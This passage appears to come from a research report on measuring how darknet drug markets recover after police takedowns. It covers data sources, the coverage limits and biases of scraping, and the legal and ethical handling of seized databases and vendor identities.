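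Companies have newer market data. DarkOwl collected listings, vendor names and reviews in 2025, but only 16 percent of the listings had any reviews, and it warns that vendors may have written some of those themselves. GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) also covers trade outside the markets, drawing on hundreds of social media and messaging channels as well as dozens of darknet markets. Researchers would probably need an agreement with these organisations to get the underlying records.

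Researchers could also collect their own data by scraping, or using software to copy a market's public pages. *Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022) compared scrapes of Hansa with the database police had seized. The scrapes missed about 46 percent of objects such as listings and reviews, and revenue estimates based on them came to about a quarter of the true $50 million. In simulations, a single scrape captured 14 percent of a market on average.

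Missing some sales would not affect the measured recovery time if researchers missed the same share before and after the closure, but a change in that share would. For example, if they captured 50 percent of sales before a closure and 40 percent while the next market was overloaded, a full recovery would look like a recovery to only 80 percent of earlier sales.

Frequent scraping is also essential for measuring relisting times. If each scrape has a 50 percent chance of finding a new listing, researchers who scrape weekly would first see it an average of 10.5 days after the vendor posted it, compared with 1.5 days if they scrape daily. The error from weekly scraping would therefore be much larger than the day or two that agents might save.

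When markets limit the number of requests, Cuevas and colleagues suggest scraping the most popular listings first. That is sensible for estimating revenue, but it would miss many of the small vendors who may have the most to gain from an agent. Researchers also have to start scraping before a takedown, because police may take the site offline without warning and some markets delete old reviews, as Dream Market did after 150 days.

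### Legal and ethical limits

The most complete records are those police seize, but access to them is tightly restricted. Cuevas and colleagues analysed Hansa's database at police premises with approval from the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. They could take out only aggregate figures, under strict supervision, and a police privacy officer checked that these identified nobody. A similar arrangement for Archetyp could give researchers the sales and vendor records from before the closure, but they would still need to find the vendors elsewhere afterwards.

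Scraping public pages raises fewer problems. Carnegie Mellon University's ethics board decided that scraping market data without personal identifiers was not research on human subjects. Cuevas and colleagues limited their requests to avoid burdening the Tor network and did not interact with anyone on the market. Other universities may decide differently, and the law on visiting or copying such sites varies by country. Researchers should get legal advice first, especially if a market might contain illegal images or stolen personal data.

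Following vendors from one market to another is more sensitive than counting sales, because it creates a list of linked accounts that could expose someone to arrest or blackmail. The links may also be wrong. Researchers could replace usernames with random codes, keep the key separately and publish only group averages. They should also decide in advance how to respond if police ask for the list. Forum quotations can also identify people, so Vu and colleagues paraphrased theirs to prevent readers from searching for the original posts and finding out who wrote them.
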